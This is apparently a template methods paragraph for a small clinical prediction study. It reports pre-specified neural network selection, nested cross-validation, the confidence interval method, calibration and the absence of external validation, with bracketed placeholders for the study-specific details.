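> We developed a neural network to predict [outcome] in 200 patients, 60 of whom had the outcome. We chose the 20 predictors from earlier research, without using our outcome data. We compared six configurations: no hidden layer, one hidden layer of 10 neurons, and two hidden layers of 50 neurons, each with a weight decay of 0.01 or 0.1. We fixed this list and the selection rule before training any network on the real outcomes, and we tried no other configurations. We trained every network for 200 epochs without early stopping. For networks with a hidden layer, we averaged the predicted probabilities from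 five random starts. We scored the configurations by log loss in 5-fold cross-validation, repeated five times with the same folds for all six. For each size, we kept the weight decay with the lower log loss. We then chose the smallest network unless a larger one lowered the log loss by more than one standard deviation of the paired difference, which we estimated by bootstrapping patients. To estimate performance, we repeated the whole procedure, including imputation and scaling, in every training part of an outer 5-fold cross-validation, which we ran ten times with new folds. Each outer training part had 160 patients (48 events). We used the other 40 patients (12 events) only to score the chosen network. We report the average of the 50 outer-fold AUCs. Its 95% confidence interval uses the Hanley-McNeil standard error for 60 events and 140 non-events, widened by a factor of 1.5 because cross-validated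 predictions are not independent. We assessed calibration with the same outer-fold predictions. We also ran [pretrained model and version] at its default settings on the same outer folds and report its results separately. We produced the final model by running the selection procedure on all 200 patients. We have not tested this model on patients from another hospital or a later period. Our code and the cross-validated predictions of all six configurations are available at [repository].
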